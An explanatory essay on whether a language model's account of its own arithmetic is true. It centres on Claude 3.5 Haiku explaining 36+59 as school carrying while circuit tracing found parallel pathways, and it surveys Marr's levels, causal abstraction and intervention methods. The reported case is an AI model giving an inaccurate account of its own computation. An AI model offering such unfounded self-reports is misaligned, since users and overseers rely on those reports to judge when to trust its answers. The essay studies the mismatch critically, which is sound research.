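# Levels of description and when a language model's account of its own computation is wrong

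## What did the model say about 36+59, and what was found inside it?

A user can ask a large language model, a program that continues text, how it arrived at something it has just written. Its reply is a self-description. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, can sometimes compare a self-description with a trace of the computation behind the answer, and the two do not always agree. Whether a disagreement is an error depends partly on the level of description. One process can have several true descriptions, and a coarse one may omit nearly all the detail without being wrong.

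*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) reports a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers asked the model for 36+59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and said it then added the tens (3+5+1=9) to reach 95. This explanation describes the carry algorithm taught in schools.

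Lindsey and colleagues had already traced how the model adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. They then asked the model about its method because they were curious whether it could articulate it, and concluded "Apparently not!" They describe the exchange as a simple instance of the model having a capability but lacking "metacognitive" insight into it, that is, knowledge of its own thinking.

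### Tokens, layers and features

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the usual design for language models. It splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols) and produces new tokens one at a time. For each token position, it holds a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For example, the position of an equals sign can receive information about the two numbers before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a set of artificial neurons, processes the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the list, and later layers use what earlier ones have added. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token from the final list.

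The model gets whatever procedure it has for addition from training, which adjusts the strengths of its connections over an enormous amount of text to improve its predictions. Nobody programs the individual steps. A model that must answer in one word can't write out intermediate results, so all the arithmetic has to happen inside its layers before "95" appears.

Researchers can record every number in this process, but interpreting the numbers is harder because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something, such as "the sum ends in 5". Features can affect a model's output. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how one model's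 output kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened its feature for the bridge. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together produce a behaviour.

To find the features and circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers studied a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original and is easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, explains how they built it. They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. Training penalised the CLT for having many features active at once, which tends to give each feature a recognisable meaning. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.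 An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how these features influenced each other and the output. The strength of each arrow is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. Since even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, the researchers keep only the most influential ones and group similar features by hand under a single label. The graph describes the replacement model, which can introduce errors of its own, so it is a hypothesis about the original model.

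### The reported circuit

For the basic trace, the researchers used the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They worked out what each feature responds to by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which sums activated the feature at the equals sign. A diagonal band in the plot means the feature tracks the approximate size of the sum, and a regular grid of points means it tracks the last digits of the two numbers.

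The low-precision pathway tracks approximate magnitudes. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for "the sum is near 92". The labels are rough, and both 57 and 60 stand in for 59. A parallel pathway ignores magnitude. Features for a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for adding something that ends in exactly 9, which feeds into one that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. That feature activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues call the 6-and-9 feature a lookup table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and they note that many people have memorised the same table.

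Ameisen and colleagues explain why some such intermediate step is necessary. A feature becomes active when its summed inputs pass a threshold. If g(a) is the first number's contribution and h(b) is the second's, with the threshold folded in, the feature is active when g(a)+h(b) is above zero. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on both 1+4 and 2+3, so g(1)+h(4) and g(2)+h(3) would both be above zero, and so would their total. That total is also the total of g(1)+h(3) and g(2)+h(4), so at least one of these must be above zero too. The feature would then also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, where the sum is 4 or 6. No feature can therefore get from the separate numbers to their sum in one step. The lookup features provide the intermediate step by detecting particular combinations first.

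Neither pathway produces the answer by itself, but together they do, because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. *Circuit Tracing* gives a more detailed description, which adds a third path of moderate precision and a late feature for sums ending in 95. The estimate and the last digit converge on this feature just before the output. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features on one pathway in the model itself, the other stayed mostly intact. The parallel-pathway account is that the model computes a rough estimate and an exact last digit side by side and then combines them.

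The model's account partly matches the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe. Its step "6+9=15" partly corresponds to the lookup feature, which also takes a 6 and a 9 and produces the 5. The account and the circuit differ in how they reach the tens digit. On paper, 3 and 5 make 8, and the carried 1 turns the 8 into a 9. The circuit has no step that carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. Instead, an estimate of the sum's size determines whether the answer is 85 or 95, and the model computes this estimate in parallel with the last digit rather than deriving it from that digit.

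Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the 6-and-9 feature was active, to see whether it responds to addition more generally or only to prompts like this one. They found it in tables of astronomical measurements, in a column of costs rising by a fixed amount, and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995, so the model is again adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Several features from the plain arithmetic graph reappear in the graph for the citation, along with others that carry information about when the journal began. This suggests that the feature is not just a memorised response to one sum.

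Lindsey and colleagues also computed a graph for the conversational prompt, to check whether the model carried the 1 when a person asked it and used the parallel pathways only for the bare "calc:" prompt. Tracing back from the answer 95, they found the same set of input, addition, lookup and sum features. Because the trace started from the answer and not from the words of the explanation, it is evidence about how the model added but has no bearing on how the model composed its sentence about carrying.

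### Learning to add and learning to explain

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different learning processes. The model learns to give explanations by simulating those in its training data, and people who explain addition in writing describe carrying. It learns to add because training adjusts its connections until it outputs the right numbers, without any text describing which internal steps to use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, gives the same explanation more tentatively, as what the mismatch "may reflect".

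A forum essay, *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, reaches a similar view from a general argument about training. In the first and largest phase, a model learns to predict text that others wrote. Introspection would help little with this, and the word "I" in such text refers to the writer. To continue a forum user's account of their own mental imagery, the model needs a good understanding of people, and its own internal states are irrelevant. Later phases do train a model on its own output, by rewarding answers that people prefer or code and proofs that pass a check. The essay grants that introspection might conceivably be useful there, but finds no clear explanation of how.

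This is a plausible account of why training puts little pressure on a model to describe itself accurately, but it doesn't establish whether this particular description is inaccurate. A pupil who learned to recite the carrying rule by imitating a textbook may still add that way. The argument does cast doubt on whether the self-description is causally grounded, that is, caused by the internal process it describes. When the model explained itself, the problem and the answer were already in its context, and it could have produced the same explanation from these alone, regardless of how it had computed the answer.

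The evidence is also narrow and fairly old. It concerns one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, although Ameisen and colleagues saw the same structure in a smaller 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as existence proofs, chosen because the method worked. Newer models may differ in how well they can report on themselves. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, for several kinds of access to their own internal states. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine, generally did best, and could detect and name a concept planted in their activity about 20% of the time. The same paper still lists descriptions of how a model calculates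 among the self-reports that can be inaccurate. Detecting a planted concept is a different task from explaining arithmetic, so these results do not show how accurately a later model would describe its calculation of 36+59.

### False, or true at a higher level?

Queloz and Beckmann consider Claude's explanation false. They write that carrying is a sound way to add 36 and 59, but the mechanistic analysis shows that Claude did not add them that way. Claude can perform the calculation and can explain a calculation, but the two abilities are not integrated as they normally are in people, whose stated principles usually also guide what they do. Queloz and Beckmann object to this mismatch between performance and explanation. They do not object to the parallel pathways as a way of adding, since heuristics that are individually imprecise can be reliable in combination.

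The other reading is that "I carried the 1" describes the same process at a higher level. Suppose someone says that a spreadsheet added up a column from top to bottom. That statement leaves out the binary digits and logic gates the processor used to do this, but it is still true. It would be false if the software had split the column into four blocks and summed them simultaneously, even with the same total. So a simple description may leave out the machinery, but the steps it mentions have to correspond to something that happened.

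Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define that correspondence precisely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a complicated system implements a simple algorithm when suitable interventions on the system correspond, under a translation, to changes in the algorithm's steps. It adds that a claim of implementation can be true without being deeply explanatory. If that is right, the absence of a feature labelled "carry" from the published diagram does not refute the model's account, because a carry might be spread over many features. The correct answer doesn't support the account either, since both methods give 95. The question is whether anything in the model's activity plays the role of the carried 1 on paper, so that altering it would change the tens digit as the school method predicts.

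## At which level of description does "I carried the one" make its claim?

Anyone who defends "I carried the one" as a higher-level truth has to say which levels they mean. Cognitive scientists usually take theirs from the vision researcher David Marr, and interpretability researchers have begun to do the same. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, set out three levels at which an information-processing machine must be understood to be understood completely. The chapter's main example is a machine that adds.

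### Marr's cash register

Marr's example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. It computes addition, which maps a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 4, to a single number, 7. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits how people expect shopping to work. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item for a refund should cancel the purchase. The total should stay the same if the goods arrive in a different order, or if the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Marr takes these conditions to define addition. They hold however the machine writes its numbers and whatever steps it follows.

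The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents the numbers and the steps it takes from input to output. The same number is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each system makes some facts easy to see and others hard. For example, powers of 10 are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, and powers of 2 are easy to recognize in binary. The algorithm often depends on the representation, as with column addition, which is easy with Arabic numerals and awkward with Roman ones. For the cash register, Marr picks Arabic numerals and the usual rules of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying if their sum exceeds 9.

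The implementation level covers the physical machinery. Marr notes that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, although one has a brain and the other has wires and transistors.

Marr's own example therefore puts carrying at the algorithmic level. "I added 36 and 59" would be a true computational-level statement about Claude 3.5 Haiku. "I carried the 1" also describes a carrying step and implies that the model worked with separate decimal digits. The parallel-pathway account describes representations and steps too, but its steps run in parallel, while those of the school method run in order. Marr treats the difference between serial and parallel processing as a difference between algorithms, so on his scheme the two accounts seem to be rivals at the same level.

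Marr's own research included a rivalry of this kind. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match up the images from the two eyes, and later proposed a different one. The computational theory stayed the same. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the first algorithm, and gave the best evidence that it uses roughly the second. Although both algorithms did the same job, Marr did not defend the first as a higher-level description of the second.

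### Coarser and finer algorithms

An appeal to a higher level can still succeed if the algorithmic level itself contains coarser and finer descriptions, as it plausibly does. The carry algorithm doesn't specify how to find that 6 and 9 make 15. A child who counts on their fingers and a child who remembers the answer are both carrying. The model's lookup feature for a 6 and a 9 might just be another way to add those digits.

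Several theorists have divided up the space between Marr's levels. Marr's earlier report, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels, including one between algorithm and hardware at which an algorithm is tied to particular mechanisms. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) considered bringing back a similar split in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and John Anderson both suggested separating algorithms from the cognitive architecture that runs them. Ron McClamrock's *Marr's Three Levels* criticises the three-way scheme as misleading because complex systems have many levels of organisation.

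In *Explanation in Computational Psychology* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a "level 1.5" between the computational and algorithmic levels. A description at this level specifies the information a process draws on but not the steps that use it. The carry algorithm draws on the sums of single digits in both the ones and the tens. On the parallel-pathway account, the model draws on the last digits of such sums and on rough sizes. So at level 1.5 the two descriptions agree about the information used to produce the final 5 but disagree about the 9.

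The level of a description also depends on which part of a system we consider. Hamrick and Mohamed describe a program that learned to play Atari games. The network that processes the screen image is part of the program's implementation, but it has its own goal, algorithm and implementation when considered by itself. Similarly, a step in a coarse algorithm can contain a more detailed algorithm.

The best case for the model's explanation builds on this. Suppose the coarse algorithm is to find the last digit, check whether the ones overflow, and set the tens digit accordingly. The tens digits of 36 and 59 alone leave the sum anywhere from 80 to 98, so a final 5 allows both 85 and 95. To choose correctly, the model needs a size estimate that also reflects that 6 and 9 are large. In written addition, the carried 1 supplies this information. If the size estimate supplies it in the network, a defender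 could say that the model did carry, in a spread-out and approximate way, and that the parallel pathways are the finer algorithm it used to do so.

To have carried, the model must compute an intermediate state from the ones digits and then use it to set the tens digit. Containing information about the carry is not enough. A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 gives 95 for 36+59. Nobody would say that the table carried, even though anyone can work out from the answer that a 1 must have gone over to the tens, because 9−3−5=1.

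### Same answers and same steps

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a general version of this demand. Two processes are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same steps, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, asks how researchers could identify these operations, which make up a system's functional architecture. A strongly equivalent model has to include every basic representational state, meaning any state that stands for something and helps explain behaviour. If researchers find another such state partway through a supposedly basic operation, the operation isn't basic.

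Pylyshyn accepts that behaviour has useful descriptions at many levels, but objects to picking whichever is most convenient. The chapter quotes a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems, that a description can be too coarse or too fine. It is too coarse if the real problem solving happens inside one of its steps. It is too fine if its steps look arbitrary because it leaves out the larger plan that determines them. "I added them" is too coarse to describe the method. A list of the 200 or so features active on a token could be too fine, if the network did follow a plan such as carrying.

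A coarse algorithm can even meet Pylyshyn's standard. A machine executes an algorithm directly only if it has a basic operation for each elementary step. Alan Turing's original machine keeps its symbols in a line on a tape, so it can't directly run a method that fetches a symbol by its name. But it can imitate a machine that can, and the imitated machine then runs the method. In the same way, a network with no carrying operation could imitate a machine that has one. It would have to imitate the carrying step itself, with some state in the role of the carry, rather than only produce the right sums.

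Pylyshyn's evidence for the steps a person goes through includes response times, mistakes and what the person says while working. Response times reveal little about how a language model produces a one-word answer, because the computation passes through the same layers for every sum. Mistakes can reveal more. Pylyshyn cites studies by Brown, Burton and others that reconstructed detailed subtraction procedures from children's wrong answers, which would otherwise look like random slips. He warns that people often omit states they went through when they report their thinking, and that they may offer "retrospective rationalizations".

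*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is more sceptical. It argues that psychologists cannot use timing or verbal reports to choose between computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. Psychologists would therefore have to study mental procedures and brain processes together. This is hard with people but much easier with a language model, because researchers can record and alter its internal states.

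Strong equivalence is too strict a test for an ordinary explanation, though, because someone who says "I carried the 1" doesn't mean to list every basic state of their brain. Only the steps the speaker mentions, and the way those steps depend on each other, have to match what happened. Causal abstraction turns this requirement into a formal test.

### Do networks implement rules or compete with them?

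Psychologists had a very similar argument in 1985. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had proposed a connectionist model of memory, a network of simple units in which each memory is spread over many weighted connections. Donald Broadbent responded in *A question of levels* (1985). According to Rumelhart and McClelland's reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), Broadbent accepted that the brain probably stores memories this way, but considered this a fact about implementation, on which psychological evidence had no bearing because psychology belonged at the computational level.

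Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had skipped the algorithmic level, where most psychological theories belong. Their network was a proposal about how people store and retrieve information, so it competed with older theories such as John Morton's logogen model, in which each word has its own detector, called a logogen. Broadbent had also argued that a distributed system can compute only what a localised one can. They answered that this equivalence is too weak, since two sorting methods can put the same list in order while one takes far longer on long lists. They added that two models can make the same predictions about some data without one being an implementation of the other.

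Many of their colleagues had a different idea of levels, borrowed from programming. They compared a theory like Morton's to a program in a high-level language such as Pascal, and the network to the assembly code, the low-level instructions into which a compiler translates that program. Rumelhart and McClelland thought the analogy very misleading. The assembly code is an exact match for the Pascal because the compiler produced it from the Pascal. If a programmer writes the assembly code directly, there may be no Pascal program that matches it.

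Claude's arithmetic came from training, not from a compiled program, so nothing guarantees that it has an exact high-level description, let alone that this description is the school method.

Rumelhart and McClelland preferred an analogy from physics, which they credited to Paul Smolensky. Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory make the same predictions over much of their range, and Newtonian mechanics is often simpler to use. But it is an approximation, and physicists know where it fails. A psychological theory built on logogens might be the same kind of approximation. The network need not contain a definite number of logogens and could have the functional equivalent of half of one. Similarly, some state in a network could behave like a carried 1 on certain sums and not on others.

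Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned the analogy into a general hypothesis. When people consciously follow rules they have been taught, one after another, a symbolic description fits them closely. Practised skill and intuition, however, can be described exactly only in terms of the numerical activity of many small units, and any description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. In these cases symbolic rules approximate what the network does but are not implemented in it, and part of the theorist's job is to work out when and why the approximation holds.

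Smolensky also suggested how a single network could do both. A system that has learned a language can store rules as sentences, retrieve them one at a time and act on each. With enough practice, its connections come to produce the answer directly, before the slower process has retrieved its first rule. Smolensky was writing about the human mind, decades before today's language models, and was proposing a research programme more than reporting results. But the distinction fits a model that can either give "95" at once or write out a column addition. "I carried the 1" might describe the written calculation almost exactly. It would describe the one-word answer only approximately at best, and only if some pattern of activity in the model behaves at least roughly like a carry.

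### The levels in a trained network

For the Atari program, Hamrick and Mohamed put the goal of maximising the score at Marr's computational level, the learning method at the algorithmic level, and the network's design at the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that this leaves out what the network represents and does once it has learned. They add that without some interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially, with lists of numbers as the representations and the entire pass through the layers as the algorithm. On that reading, neither carrying nor the parallel pathways would be Claude's algorithm. Both are interpretations, and they need evidence that the network's activity divides up in the way they describe.

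Ku and colleagues begin at the computational level with the training objective, which is easier to understand than the network because people chose it. A language model is trained mainly to predict the next token, and this can affect its behaviour even on other tasks. They cite a test in which GPT-4, a much older model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. At this level, adding 36 and 59 is a different problem from explaining how one added them, which fits the view of Lindsey and colleagues that the model learned the two separately.

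Ku and colleagues also observe that algorithm and implementation are hard to separate in neural networks. A programmer can write down an algorithm before choosing a computer to run it on, but researchers have to infer a trained network's algorithm from its behaviour and machinery. The feature for "the sum ends in 5" is a pattern of activity, which belongs to the implementation, but it also represents the last digit, which belongs to the algorithm.

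This blurring might seem to help someone defending the model's account. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues places studies of circuits at the implementation level. It also uses the cash register and carrying as an example. If the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found is only an implementation, the algorithm it implements could still be the school method.

This argument has two problems. Lindsey et al. describe what the features represent and how they combine to give the answer, which makes their account at least partly algorithmic by Marr's definition. And even if it were purely an account of machinery, that machinery would still have to implement carrying for "I carried the one" to be true. He et al. themselves say that descriptions at different levels must be consistent, and that knowing about a physical system narrows down which algorithms it could be running.

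### What does "how did you get that?" ask for?

The argument so far has assumed that the person asking wants to know the causal history of the answer, meaning what happened inside the model to produce it. An explanation of that history is true if the steps it mentions took place and led to 95. Lindsey and colleagues took the question this way, as did Queloz and Beckmann. The wording of the reply supports them, since "I added the ones" is in the first person and the past tense. An explanation can be true in this sense without being causally grounded, as when a pupil recites the carrying rule from a textbook and also happens to add that way.

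A pupil who asks a classmate the same question may just want a method that gives the answer. The explanation is then correct if anyone who follows the method properly gets 95. The model's explanation passes this test, and Queloz and Beckmann already grant that carrying is a sound way to add these numbers. But advice to start at 36 and count up 59 times would also pass, so an explanation can be correct in this sense without describing anything about the model.

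The question can also be a request for a justification, that is, a reason to believe that the answer is 95. A good justification needs true steps that together establish the answer, whether or not the speaker used them to find it. A chess player may see a strong move at once and only afterwards work out the variations that show why it is strong. The sums in Claude's explanation are correct and establish 95, so the explanation succeeds as a justification. If the model checked its answer this way while explaining it, "I carried the 1" could also be a true report of the check, though not of how the model first arrived at 95.

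Finally, the reply may describe what the model would write if it worked the sum out. "I carried the 1" is then true if the model writes out a column addition with a carry when asked to show its working for sums like this one. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model, by asking for the working on a range of new sums and counting how often it includes carrying. In the exchange that Lindsey and colleagues report, the model had answered in one word without showing any working, so the past tense is misleading on this reading even if the underlying claim is true.

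No one seems to have defended the non-causal readings in print in the discussion of 36+59. Smolensky comes closest to providing a basis for defending them, but his theory is about human thought, and he doesn't discuss what people mean when they ask how someone got an answer. His distinction between intuition and rules gives some support to the reading on which the model describes what it would write, since the same system could produce the sum directly and could also follow the school method step by step. For the justification reading, the relevant example is a system he imagines that constructs mathematical proofs, using intuition to suggest the steps and explicit rules to verify them. On either idea, a description of the rules still isn't a true account of what intuition did.

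The causal reading matters most to someone who wants to know when to trust the model's sums. A person who carries but sometimes forgets the 1 gets answers that are ten too low, and only when the ones add up to 10 or more. A system that combines the last digit with a poor estimate of the total could be ten too high or ten too low, whether or not the sum involves a carry. Someone who took the model's explanation as a causal history would therefore check only the sums that involve a carry, and could miss errors in the rest.

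## When does a simple algorithm truly describe a complicated network?

The theory of causal abstraction began with the question of when a detailed scientific model and a simpler one describe the same causes. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces it to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, whose motivating example was cholesterol. An older model treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments seemed to show that raising it could either increase or reduce the risk. The total combines two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently, so the result depends on which kind goes up. Total cholesterol is a real quantity, but it fails as a cause in the simple model because setting it to a given value has no definite effect.

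The carried 1 in 36+59 raises the same problem, since anyone can calculate it whether or not it causes anything inside the model.

### The algorithm and the network as causal graphs

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) adapts the theory to neural networks. It defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. The model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, overriding its mechanism, and everything downstream changes accordingly.

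*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, represents the carry algorithm for adding two-digit numbers as a graph of this kind. Its inputs are the two tens digits and the two ones digits. Arrows run from the ones digits to the carry and to the last digit of the answer. The rest of the answer depends on the tens digits and the carry.

A neural network is also a causal model, but a very large one. Every activation (a number the network computes while it runs) is a variable, and the network's weights fix the mechanism that produces it. As Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers in a sense already know all the low-level causes of an answer. They don't know whether the small graph correctly simplifies the large one.

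### The alignment map and the condition it must meet

An alignment map connects the two graphs. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of network variables, along with a function that translates the state of that set into a value. For the carry, the set might be a group of activations at the position of the second number in some middle layer, and the function would turn each pattern of activations into a 0 or a 1. The sets can't overlap, and none can be empty, so every variable in the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network. The map doesn't have to cover every network variable, so a true description can leave out nearly the whole network.

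Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging some of the values that a group can take. Losing detail in this way can improve a causal description. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It is misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at scarlet, so the coarser description, "red", is better.

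The alignment is correct if two routes lead to the same place. One route is to intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's variables. The other is to translate the intervention first, carry it out on the algorithm, and let the algorithm run. Let L be the low-level network, H the high-level algorithm, i an intervention on the network, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation of a whole network state. The condition, in slightly simplified notation, is

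τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. If it holds, and τ comes from an alignment map that treats each variable separately, then H is a constructive abstraction of L. The total-cholesterol model fails. Raising LDL and raising HDL by the same amount both translate into the same change in the total, but they lead to different risks of heart disease, so no single prediction from the simple model can match both.

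### Swapping the carry between two sums

To use this condition, researchers have to intervene on the network, but they don't know in advance which activation values would mean "carry 0". Values picked at random might also put the network in a state it never enters by itself. An interchange intervention, often called activation patching, avoids both problems by copying activation values from another run. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations that supposedly hold the variable. They then run it on a second input, the base, and replace the same activations with the recorded values.

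In Mueller and colleagues' example, the base is 17+25 and the source is 30+47. The ones digits of the base add up to 12, so its carry is 1 and its answer is 42. The ones digits of the source add up to 7, so its carry is 0. Running the algorithm on the base with the source's carry gives 1+2+0=3 for the tens and leaves the ones digit at 2, so the answer changes from 42 to 32. If the recorded activations hold the carry, copying them from the network's run on 30+47 into its run on 17+25 should also produce 32.

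This is a demanding prediction because 32 isn't the right answer to either sum. If the network still answers 42, the copied activations probably don't influence the tens digit. An answer of 77, the sum of 30 and 47, would suggest that the activations hold the entire result of the source sum, not just its carry.

Some pairs of sums don't separate these possibilities. Mueller and colleagues also use pairs such as 17+75 and 11+71, where the tens digits match and only the carry differs, which makes the swap less likely to disturb something else. Removing the carry from 17+75 changes the answer from 92 to 82. But 82 is also the sum of 11 and 71, so the result would be the same if the swapped activations held the source's whole answer, a possibility that the 17+25 example rules out.

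A single success might be luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching swaps:

IIA = (number of pairs with matching outputs) / (number of pairs tested)

On this measure, Mueller and colleagues found at best faint signs of a carry variable in the two models they tested.

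Even a perfect IIA is weaker evidence than a constructive abstraction. Interchange interventions use only states that some real input produces, so *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats agreement under them as a separate, weaker relation. IIA also checks only whether the network's final output matches the algorithm's answer after the intervention, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. The investigator therefore has to choose swaps for which rival algorithms would give different answers.

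### What an intervention adds to a right answer

Geiger and colleagues note that a graph with two variables, an input that causes an output, can represent any behaviour, so a network giving the same answers as an algorithm is no evidence that it takes the same steps. Ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA. If the base and the source are the same sum, the swap replaces each activation with itself, so IIA measures only whether the network gets the sum right.

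Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the difference with a small logic task in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer language model, to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" is true in exactly the same cases, and the network saw only inputs and correct answers, so it could have learned either. Its 99.7% accuracy doesn't show which one it learned. But the two formulas have different intermediate steps, which researchers can look for and swap. Li and colleagues found a state that behaved as "A and B" and concluded that the network uses the first formula.

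Researchers can also look inside a network by training a probe, a separate program that tries to read a variable off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but this wouldn't mean that the pond represents the word. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a probe can succeed on a state that plays no part in producing the network's output.

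Probing is especially weak evidence that a network carries when it adds. Wherever the network's state contains information about both ones digits, a good enough probe could compute the carry from them, even if the network never does. An interchange intervention tests whether later layers use that state as a carry.

### Finding a variable that no single neuron holds

The swap has to be made at a specific place in the network, but a variable often has no dedicated neuron. Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example in which two neurons store two yes-or-no variables along axes rotated 20 degrees from the neurons' own. When both variables are 1, the neurons' activations are about 1.28 and 0.60. Switching only the first variable to 0 requires changing both activations, to about 0.34 and 0.94. Copying just one neuron's activation from another run would disturb both variables. Rotating the axes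 back by 20 degrees gives each variable its own axis, so one can be swapped without changing the other.

Researchers treat a language model's activations at one token position as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They don't know beforehand which direction in that space corresponds to a given variable in an algorithm, so they use distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it from examples. They first choose the algorithm, the variable, and a layer and token position to search. They start with a random direction and make interchange interventions that swap only the part of the activations along that direction. After each batch, they compare the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions and adjust the direction, but not the network, to reduce the mismatch.

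For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

new activity = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

where h_base and h_source are the activations in the two runs and v·h measures how far h extends along v. The formula takes out the base's amount of v and puts in the source's. It leaves everything at right angles to v as it was. Researchers often use several directions together when one isn't enough to hold the variable. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, searched for sets of 64, 128 and 256.

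DAS searches for directions that make the algorithm fit, so it may find one that works only on the sums used in the search. Mueller and colleagues therefore keep separate sums for testing. Even so, Muratore and Mathis warn that more than one set of directions can pass the test, and that a swap can change the output by a route unrelated to the variable. They also restrict themselves to linear maps, such as rotations, because a success with more flexible maps is weaker evidence. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines the extreme case of this problem. If the search fails, the variable may be absent, or it may be in another layer or in a form that no set of directions can isolate.

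### How wrong is an approximate description?

A trained network rarely satisfies the condition for every intervention, so researchers need a way to measure how close it comes. Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern extended the theory to approximate abstraction. According to Zhang, they use a distance function to compare the simple model's result with the detailed model's. Geiger and colleagues report that the original proposal takes the largest distance over all interventions, so a description is scored by its worst case.

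Geiger and colleagues generalise this into a graded notion of faithfulness. The investigator decides how to compare the two results of an intervention, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. IIA scores each comparison as 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, then averages the scores over the pairs in the test set. An output of 33 therefore gets the same score as an output of 77 when the expected output is 32.

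One of their worked examples depends on carrying. The average difference between the last digit of a sum and the total of the two numbers' last digits is 4.5, but no individual sum has that difference. If the last digits add up to less than 10, the two quantities are equal, and otherwise they differ by exactly 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so the average is 4.5. Treating the two quantities as equal is therefore an approximation with a worst-case error of 10 that is exactly right 55% of the time. All three figures are correct, but you can't tell from any one of them that the approximation fails on exactly the sums with a carry.

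The choice of inputs matters just as much. Half of the pairs that Mueller and colleagues use for addition are random, and in about half of those the base and the source have the same carry, so the answer should not change. In the other half of the test set, the answer should always change. A swap with no effect would therefore score about 25%, and Muratore and Mathis got 26% when they swapped randomly chosen directions. If all the pairs had been random, a swap with no effect would have scored about 50%. Mueller and colleagues also exclude sums that the model gets wrong, so their scores reflect only how it adds when it succeeds.

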